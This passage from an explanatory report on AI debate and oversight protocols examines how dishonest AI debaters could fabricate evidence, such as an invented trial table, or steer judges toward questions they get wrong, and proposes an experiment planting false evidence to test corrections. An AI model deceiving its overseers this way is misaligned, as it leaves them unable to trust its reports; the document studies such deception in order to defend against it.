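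There is better evidence that confident verdicts are more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. With a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. UK AISI distinguishes between giving less weight to a judge's uncertain verdicts and giving less weight to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second method protects against judges who are always sure of themselves, but it requires a record of how each judge performed on questions with known answers.

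Neither method is safe if false evidence makes judges more confident. Suppose two judges accept the invented table and are each 95% confident that the drug works, while three judges doubt it and are each 60% confident that the summary is wrong. Simple voting gives the right verdict by three to two, but adding up the confidence scores gives the wrong one by 190 to 180. Carro and colleagues planted no fabricated items, so their result does not show how weighted voting would perform here.

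Discussion did not help the human judges. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI models, one arguing for each answer. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

An experiment with panels of AI judges showed that discussion can do harm. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about a topic, showed them a debate on it and had them deliberate for three rounds. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a correct view 25.8% of the time, but switched from a wrong view to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The correct minorities in panels of three had reported slightly more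 confidence than the mistaken ones, so lower confidence does not explain why they gave way more often.

Requiring the panel to agree made this worse. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time under this requirement, up from 25.1% without it, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The pattern reversed when the researchers drew the judges from five different models and gave them different personas. In these mixed panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With three judges, the reversal was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy in any of the arrangements.

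People may not behave like these panels, because the researchers had planted the models' beliefs, and the human groups showed no overall loss from discussion. Still, a cautious protocol can easily record every judge's verdict before the judges talk, and it can give more weight to a judge who has checked the source. If one judge opens the trial report and finds that the table isn't there, four others who never looked should not be able to outvote that judge. The protocol can suspend the vote until someone confirms what is on the page.

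### When debaters choose what the judge decides

So far, someone other than the debaters has chosen the judges' questions. In many theoretical debate protocols, the debaters help choose them. The debate about counting prime numbers was *recursive* in this sense, because the debaters' moves decided which number the judge tested. Twenty successive two-way splits narrow about a million possible questions to one.

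Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine this risk in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, they argue that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win by steering towards questions that judges get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. If one judge is bad with percentages and another is easily impressed by jargon, a question that misleads the first may not mislead the second. A jury whose members share a bias gives no such protection, however many judges it has.

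A designer therefore needs to know how accurately judges answer the worst question a debater can find, and their average accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to that. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the average case, because their debaters argued for fixed claims and could not choose new ones.

When a debate judge answers fewer questions, each answer matters more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how little of a debate a judge has to inspect. In one of its constructions, the judge checks only the single step of a computation that the debaters dispute. This saves a great deal of human effort, but the verdict then depends on a single answer. With so few questions, however, several experts can check each one.

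### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Asking a panel of judges the same question helps with random mistakes. But when people are systematically wrong about a question, a protocol has to reach its conclusion through different questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to enforce this.

Irving treats the human judge as an *oracle*, which in computer science means something that a procedure can ask for answers without knowing how it produces them. Fully checking a complicated claim might require asking the oracle an enormous number of questions, and debate is a way to skip most of them. Irving assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The questions come from some distribution, which he calls μ. The protocol then works as follows:

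1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions for rejection. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to the human, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other answer.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if some argument for the claim still holds when a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

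Letting a debater change the judge's answers works because Bob can mark exactly the questions that the human gets wrong and supply the right answers. A false claim that depends on those mistakes will then fail. But Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so some true claims will fail too. If Alice's whole case about the drug trial depends on what one table contains, Bob can overwrite the judge's answer about that table and win. Alice needs enough separate lines of evidence that Bob can't overwrite them all.

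In practice, Bob couldn't write out a decision for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the human, Cliff decides whether to reject it and is then reset to the saved state. Cross-examination uses the same method to stop a debater from changing its story. Cliff also judges a random sample of questions so that the protocol can enforce the limit. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject about ten questions in a sample of 1,000.

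Irving says this version requires Cliff to work out a great deal in advance, and he isn't sure how to fix that. He is also unsure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do. Bob can correct the human's mistakes only if it can find them.

### A small error rate in the wrong place

Irving himself raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the meaning of ε depends on which questions are counted. They could be the questions people would normally face or the ones debaters put to the judge after training, and the two sets may be very different.

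Suppose there are a million possible questions and the judge is wrong about 10,000 of them, so ε is 1%. Trained debaters might steer every debate to the same 500 of those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong about every question that is asked, even though ε is still 1%.

Whether Bob's power to overwrite answers would help depends on how the protocol measures his limit. If it measures the limit against all million questions, Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers, which is enough to correct all 500. If it measures the limit against the questions that debates reach, Bob may overwrite only five of the 500. The assumption behind the protocol is then false, because the judge's error rate on those questions is 100%, not 1%. A developer can see which questions trained debaters ask, but can't tell from the questions alone how many the judge gets wrong.

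The larger allowance also has a drawback, which the computer engineer Wei Dai raised in a comment on the proposal. Dai's example replaces the human with an imaginary oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no program can determine in every case. If Alice claims that a particular program stops, Bob can overwrite every oracle answer relevant to the claim, because these are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Alice can then win only by proving the claim without the oracle's help.

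Something similar could happen with the drug trial. If the million questions cover all of medicine and 300 of them concern this trial, Bob can overwrite all 300, and no true claim that depends on the judge's answers about the trial would survive. Dai noted that the objection assumes Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the main question. Irving's reply did not address the objection directly, but the protocol, as outlined, saves Bob's copy after the debaters receive the question, so the assumption seems correct.

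Measuring the limit separately for each case would reduce Bob's allowance to three of the 300 questions. Alice could then win with a well-supported argument. But the developer would have to assume that the judge is right about 99% of the questions in every case, which is a much stronger assumption than being right about 99% of questions across all of medicine.

### Choosing the error rate

Dai also asked how anyone could set ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, for instance by giving a team of experts more time. If they also know the distribution of questions, which he admitted is hard, they can compare those answers with the judge's.

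Suppose ordinary judges and an expert team answer the same 1,000 randomly chosen questions. They disagree on eight, and the ordinary judges are wrong each time. The judges' estimated error rate is 0.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. It could be higher still if the experts share some of the judges' mistakes, because the comparison would miss those.

Irving's second reply was to give the protocol as much tolerance for error as is practical. Developers would raise ε until the protocol stopped making useful progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. He said this option "isn't amazing" but expected that developers would have to set several safety parameters this way. However, this method does not measure how often judges are wrong. If they are wrong 3% of the time and the protocol is useful only with ε at 1% or below, the method will set ε at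 about 1% and the guarantee will not hold.

Later theoretical work also depends on how much error a problem can tolerate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols that use a single AI instead of two debaters for computations it calls *robust*, meaning the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human's answers change. It argues that this requirement is natural, since a result that a few human mistakes could overturn would not mean much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate protocol with worst-case guarantees, but only for problems that are stable enough. UK AISI notes that it may not be possible to prove a real protocol stable, and asks for experiments with human participants on how much small changes affect it.

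The question of whether one drug kept patients out of hospital may not be stable in this sense. If the verdict depends entirely on one table, one wrong answer about that table changes the verdict. Repeating the trial would provide separate support, but it would be very expensive.

### Whether fabricated evidence fits these models

In Irving's model, the judge's chance of error depends only on the question. A debater can look for questions that the judge gets wrong but can't cause new errors, as fabricated evidence does. For example, a judge who has seen only the real results may say that the drug didn't keep patients out of hospital, then say that it did after seeing the invented table. The question is the same both times, so a list of the questions the judge gets wrong, drawn up before the judge saw the table, would not include this question.

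One could keep the model by counting everything the judge has seen as part of the question. "Did the drug work?" and "Did the drug work, given this table?" would then be different questions, each with its own fixed answer. This is mathematically sound, but it vastly increases the number of possible questions and lets the debater write part of each one. An error rate measured on ordinary questions would be almost useless for predicting how often judges err on questions that contain an expertly forged table.

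An invented table can also affect the judge's answers in later cases, because the judge may remember it. To keep the judge's answers fixed, the "question" would have to include every earlier case that the judge remembers.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's proposal, made a related criticism. Tired or rushed people tend to make fairly random mistakes, but a manipulator can cause mistakes in a direction it chooses. He argued that oversight needs a much more detailed theory of human error, one that also covers each judge's skills and how hard each task is for them.

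*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses an error model that suits fabrication better. A person reviews one AI's claim through a series of checks, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. The model requires limits on how often each check can pass a false claim and how often the person can carry out the check wrongly. These limits must hold whatever the AI has said so far, so they allow for an AI that adapts its evidence to the judge.

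Suppose a false claim can pass each check at most 30% of the time, even after allowing for the person's mistakes. The chance that it passes five checks is then at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But adding checks also makes it more likely that a true claim is rejected, because it has to pass them all too. If each round has a 95% chance that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim passes all five only 77% of the time.

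The difficult part is justifying the 30%. An experiment with last year's forgeries can't justify it, because a better forgery might mislead more people. The limit has to come from the check itself. Suppose the trial took place at 40 hospitals, and the total can be false only if at least one hospital's count is false. If the total is false and the judge compares a randomly chosen hospital's count with an authentic record, the chance of finding a false count is at least 1 in 40, however persuasive the AI is. This guarantee, like the one from repeating experiments at random, is weak against a single false result. The judge would have to check 36 of the 40 hospitals to have a 90% chance of finding a single false count.

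A designer who can't get such a guarantee can still make the judge behave more like the fixed oracle in Irving's model by withholding unverified evidence and giving related cases to different judges. The designer can also divide the evidence among a panel, for example by showing two of five judges the whole debate and the other three only the verified items. An invented table that hasn't passed a check could then directly mislead at most two judges, too few for a majority. But the other three would also miss genuine evidence that hadn't been verified, and nobody has tested whether their verdicts would be better overall.

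## Testing a protocol with planted false evidence

Nobody knows how well most of these safeguards work against fabricated evidence. A designer could find out by planting false evidence in a protocol and measuring how the judges respond. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have planted fabricated AI evidence in a debate or consultancy, corrected it, and retested the same judges later. Several experiments have done some of these steps.

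### The closest existing experiments

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing such a protocol. Their conspiracy conversations resembled a consultancy in which the consultant may invent evidence. Afterwards, the people the AI had tried to convince read that it might have used false claims, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, the first conversation raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2, leaving it about 6 points below where it started.

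The correction may have been less successful than it looks, because the second conversation probably did more than withdraw the false claims. An AI arguing against a theory lowered belief in it by about 12 points even among people whom no AI had misled. The researchers also measured belief straight after the correction, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what people learn from several conversations with an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. When they were told the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful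 adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Judges in real oversight seldom get such feedback, so experience alone may not protect them.

The best example of a delayed retest comes from outside AI oversight. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) retested 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and then telling them the stories were false. The rate of false memories fell from 12% to 7%, and the stories' average truthfulness rating fell from 29 to 21 out of 100.

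*The Facade of Truth* (2026) shows that planted evidence can badly mislead model judges. GPT-5 recognised 95% of the hardest false claims without fabricated evidence. With fabricated evidence, it recognised 39% in the first round and 25% by the fifth.

| Experiment with people | False evidence from an AI | How people met it | Correction | Later retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | One AI adviser | Yes | No |
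| Jones and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers | One AI adviser | Right answers, in some groups | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | No, only a manipulative style | Debate | No | No |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | Deepfake video | Video alone | Warning beforehand | No |
| Greene and Murphy | No, researchers wrote it | News stories | Yes | After a week |

### A proposed test

The design below is a proposal that combines parts of these experiments. Nobody has run it.

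The designer first collects about 40 questions whose answers appear in real documents, on subjects obscure enough that judges start out unsure. In each case, one AI argues for the wrong answer. The designer prepares three versions of every case:

- **No false item.** The AI on the wrong side shows a genuine item that does little for its argument.
- **False item, uncorrected.** The AI shows a fabricated item of the same length, such as an invented table.
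- **False item, corrected.** The judge sees the same fabricated item, then a notice that identifies it, gives the true figures and links to the right page.

Each version runs under both debate and consultancy, which makes six groups, or *arms*. The designer randomly assigns judges to the arms. Every case appears in every arm, so a difference between arms can't be due to one having harder cases.

In debate, the opponent should be free to object to the false item, since that is how the protocol is supposed to work. "Uncorrected" therefore means only that the judge gets no official notice that the item is false. Keeping the opponent's turns fixed, as Liu and colleagues did, would hide much of the benefit of having an opponent.

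A judge would go through these steps:

1. The judge reads the question and gives a probability for each answer.
2. The judge reads a debate or questions a consultant. In the arms with a false item, the item appears at a fixed point.
3. Judges in the corrected arms read the correction. The others read a notice of similar length about something unrelated to the evidence.
4. The judge gives a verdict, a new probability and a confidence rating, then answers a related question that the AI never discussed.
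5. A week later, the judge answers questions about the record from memory, then the original question and a second related one.
6. The judge reopens the record and gives a final verdict, before the researchers explain what they planted.

The related questions test whether the false item affects later cases, such as a second summary about the same drug. Carro and colleagues have published a dataset that could serve as a model, with ten linked questions on each of ten topics. Their test of related questions was hard to interpret because the questions differed before and after the debate. In this protocol, judges who see no false item answer the same related questions as those who do, which provides the comparison that test lacked.

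Other studies suggest that such spillover happens only sometimes. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that when an AI promoted one conspiracy theory, people also came to believe more in others it had not mentioned. But in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), talking people out of conspiracy theories about an assassination did not make them less suspicious about a mass shooting a month later.

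### What to measure

*Verdict accuracy* matters most, because developers use verdicts. But measuring *graded belief*, such as a probability from 0 to 100, also detects changes in belief that are too small to reverse a verdict. A test should measure both, because people's beliefs can change without a similar change in their actions. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write social media posts, promoting a conspiracy theory changed what they believed much more than what they were willing to share.

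*Confidence* shows whether false evidence makes wrong judges surer of themselves, but the way judges are paid can distort this measure. Wen and colleagues paid programmers $9 for a fully confident judgement that was right, $1 for one that was wrong, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A programmer who thought an answer had a 50% chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used in their debates avoids this problem.

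To measure *memory of the record*, the experimenter shows the judge a figure and asks whether it came from the source document, from an AI's message or from neither. The question should distinguish remembering a figure from believing it, and should let judges say that they remember the figure from the experiment itself. Greene and Murphy asked people where they had come across each story and did not count answers such as "last survey" as false memories.

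### Telling discernment from suspicion

A judge who rejects everything will reject every forgery, so the share of forgeries a judge accepts is a poor measure by itself. *Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell genuine items from false ones (discernment) from a general tendency to accept or reject. After the verdict, the judge marks each of a mixed set of items as genuine or fabricated. If *H* is the share of genuine items the judge accepts and *F* is the share of fabricated items the judge accepts, then

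*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion to its position on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the judge can't tell the two kinds apart, and a higher value means better discernment. A positive *c* means the judge leans towards rejecting items, and a negative *c* means the judge leans towards accepting them.

Suppose a general warning and a specific correction each halve the number of forgeries that judges accept:

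| Judges (invented figures) | Genuine items accepted | Fabricated items accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| General warning | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Specific correction | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

The general warning has only made judges more suspicious, and they would now reject a quarter of the genuine evidence they used to accept from an honest debater. Counting only accepted forgeries would make the two measures look equally good.

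The mixed set should leave out the item that the notice corrected, because a judge could recognise it from memory alone. Greene and Murphy similarly calculated *d*′ at the follow-up from new stories only. Their participants reported fewer false memories after the debriefing, even of invented stories they had not seen before, but average *d*′ did not change significantly, so the drop is weak evidence that they had become more discerning.

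With only a few items per judge, some judges will accept all or none of them, which makes *z* infinite. The analyst can avoid this by estimating *d*′ for the whole arm with a statistical model that allows for differences between judges. *Meta-d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well a judge's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### How many judges it takes

The number of judges depends on the smallest effect that the test must detect. A reasonable starting point is the 8.6-point shift that manipulative arguments produced in the detective-story debates. Suppose 50% of judges rule for the wrong side without the false item and 58.6% do so with it. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of judges per arm is

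*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and risk. This gives about 520 judges. If 20% of them fail to return a week later, the designer has to recruit 650 per arm, or 3,900 for all six.

Measuring what remains after a correction takes many more judges. If 37% of the effect remains, as in one deepfake experiment, it falls from 8.6 points to 3.2, and detecting it takes about 3,800 judges per arm. With 520 per arm, the estimate would have a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so the test couldn't show whether the correction had removed the whole effect or none of it.

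A graded measure needs far fewer people. The number needed in each group is *n* = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / δ², where δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and σ is the standard deviation. The first experiment by Costello and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 17 points for changes in belief. If a false item raised belief by 13.6 points, as their AI did, and 37% of that remained, the difference would be 5.0 points.

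| What the test has to detect | Judges per arm | Recruits per arm if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rising from 50% to 58.6% | 520 | 650 |
| The 3.2 points of that rise left after a correction | 3,800 | 4,800 |
| An 8.6-point difference between debate and consultancy in how far the item shifts verdicts | 1,050 | 1,300 |
| A 5.0-point shift left on a 0–100 belief scale | 190 | 230 |

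The last row is probably optimistic, because the AI in that experiment had a whole conversation in which to persuade people, and they chose theories they were unsure about. With a standard deviation of 25, the number needed rises to about 390, still a tenth of the number for verdicts. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 20 people per group, but they were planning for a medium-sized effect, and an 8.6-point shift is below the conventional threshold for a small one.

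Giving each judge several cases also reduces the number of judges needed. One judge's verdicts tend to be correlated, so the discount for shared errors on a panel applies here too. With a correlation of *ρ*, *m* verdicts from one judge provide as much information as *m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With four planted cases per judge and an assumed correlation of 0.05, detecting the 3.2-point remainder takes about 1,100 judges per arm instead of 3,800. Four cases per judge is practical, since judges in the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues completed an average of 8.8 debates.

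The drawback is that judges learn from earlier cases. To avoid this, Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate. In the proposed test, every correction shows the judge that an AI has lied, much like the feedback that made people stop following the wrong adviser. By the fourth planted case, the judge may distrust everything. A designer can mix planted cases with ordinary ones, keep each judge in the same arm throughout, and report results from the first planted case separately.

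The number of cases also limits the test's precision, as it did with the four detective stories. If the effect of a false item varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10 points, a test with four cases has a standard error of at least 5 points, however many people take part. With 40 cases, that minimum falls to 1.6 points.

### How a test can mislead

A fictional case may exaggerate the effect of false evidence, as may have happened with the deepfake confession. Using real documents avoids this, but judges may then search for the answer online.

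Judges who guess the test's purpose will look for forgeries. Liu and colleagues sensibly asked about bias only after the verdict. The follow-up a week later is harder to disguise, so the repeated question should appear among several new ones. Matching the proportion of planted cases to what judges would meet at work also helps. UK AISI points out that nearly all the material human auditors see may be fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. A test with forgeries in half the cases would keep judges unusually alert.

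Any protocol looks safe when the fabricated evidence is unconvincing. The designer should have a capable AI produce many versions of each item and keep those that mislead the most people in a pilot study, because a model trained on judges' verdicts would also learn to produce misleading evidence. If even the strongest items don't mislead judges who hear from only one AI, the test is of little use for measuring how well the protocol corrects judges' errors.

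Most of the participants in these experiments were students or paid online workers. Trained staff may know the subject better and have more time, but they may also be tired or used to trusting the AI they work with, so it isn't obvious which group would do better. A designer can run the full test on online workers, then give some of the same cases to the staff who will do the job and compare the results.

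A correction can also fail because the judge didn't read it. Liu and colleagues made participants wait before moving to the next turn and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words per minute. A question that only a reader of the correction could answer, such as the page number of the real table, would be a better check. The main analysis should still include judges who fail this check, because some judges will skip corrections in real use. Only the corrected arms receive a correction, so excluding careless readers from those arms alone would also make the remaining judges there more careful, on average, than judges in the other arms.

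People who drop out can distort the results in a similar way. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a later 3.3-point drop in belief in other conspiracy theories was barely significant. After the researchers adjusted for who had come back, the drop was 2.3 points and no longer significant. Hackenburg and colleagues handled this well in their follow-up months later. They checked that similar shares of people returned from the AI and human conditions, then tested whether their result held under different assumptions about the missing people.

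Losing 20% of participants between sessions is plausible but not certain. In the "lost in the mall" replication, 18% of participants did not complete a survey three days later. Greene and Murphy recruited through a news website, where nearly half the participants gave no valid email address, and 24% of those who did never finished the follow-up. Paying most of the fee after the second session should reduce dropout.

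### Leaving people with false beliefs

The uncorrected arms raise the main ethical problem, because judges in those arms have to believe something false for a week. Greene and Murphy were unwilling to do this during a pandemic, so they corrected every false story at the end of the first session. They also held back half the stories until the follow-up to compare old stories with new ones. This design is good for studying corrections, but it can't show how long an uncorrected belief lasts.

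The proposed test should therefore use subjects where being wrong for a week does no harm, such as the visitor numbers of a museum in the 1960s. The drug trial would be a poor choice, because a participant might take or refuse the drug because of the false evidence. Researchers also need every participant's contact details so they can send the correction to anyone who drops out.

Researchers can get honest consent without revealing a study's design. Costello and colleagues told people in advance that information in the study might not be accurate, and Jones and colleagues said that their study involved some deception. Staff who judge AI outputs could agree in advance to see planted evidence in some of their cases over the coming months. Developers must keep the verdicts on those cases out of the training data.

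According to Greene and Murphy, a debriefing has to address the specific false information, yet fewer than a quarter of recent misinformation papers reported doing so. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that made false health claims, the researchers told participants which statements were false, stated the truth before and after repeating each one, provided reading material and answered questions. In the mall replication, Greene and colleagues also asked participants to consent again after revealing the deception, and nobody withdrew.

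Some people keep false beliefs even after careful debriefing. After two debriefings, fewer than 8% of Greene and Murphy's participants still believed each of three invented stories, but 22% still believed a fourth, which linked the programmers of a contact-tracing app to the data firm Cambridge Analytica. Researchers should test their debriefing in a pilot and drop any item that people still believe afterward. An ethics committee should review the whole plan, including what happens to participants who never return.

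### What should count as passing

A non-significant difference should not count as a pass, because a small enough study will almost always produce one. The designer should instead set a limit before the test and require the whole 95% interval for the remaining effect to lie below it. A reasonable set of conditions would be:

1. **The false item works.** It clearly raises belief in the wrong answer when one AI presents it unopposed and nobody corrects it.
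2. **The correction works and lasts.** The remaining shift in belief is below 3 points out of 100, both at once and a week later, on the original question and on related ones.
3. **Honest evidence survives.** Judges accept genuine items nearly as often as in the arm with no false item, with a loss of no more than 5 points, and *d*′ is no lower.
4. **No type of case fails badly.** The designer reports the cases with the largest remaining effects as well as the average, because a trained debater would look for those cases.

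The 3-point limit is a judgement call. A remaining effect of that size would change the verdicts only of judges who were already within three points of the dividing line, so a designer whose judges often end up near 50% should choose a stricter limit. With a standard deviation of 17 points, about 520 judges per arm would give an 80% chance of meeting the limit on one measure if the correction removed the false evidence's entire effect. The chance of meeting it on all four measures in the second condition is lower, so the designer should recruit more judges.

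A protocol that supplies a training signal has to meet a harder condition. Developers may use its verdicts before anyone corrects them, so the error rate in the uncorrected arm is the result that matters, and the designer should set a limit for it too. Showing that a false item raises the error rate in verdicts by less than 3 percentage points takes about 4,400 judges per arm, each judging one case, even if the item has no effect.

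A passing result also applies only to the AI that made the forgeries. When developers replace that AI with a more capable model, they should repeat the test with new forgeries made by the new model.
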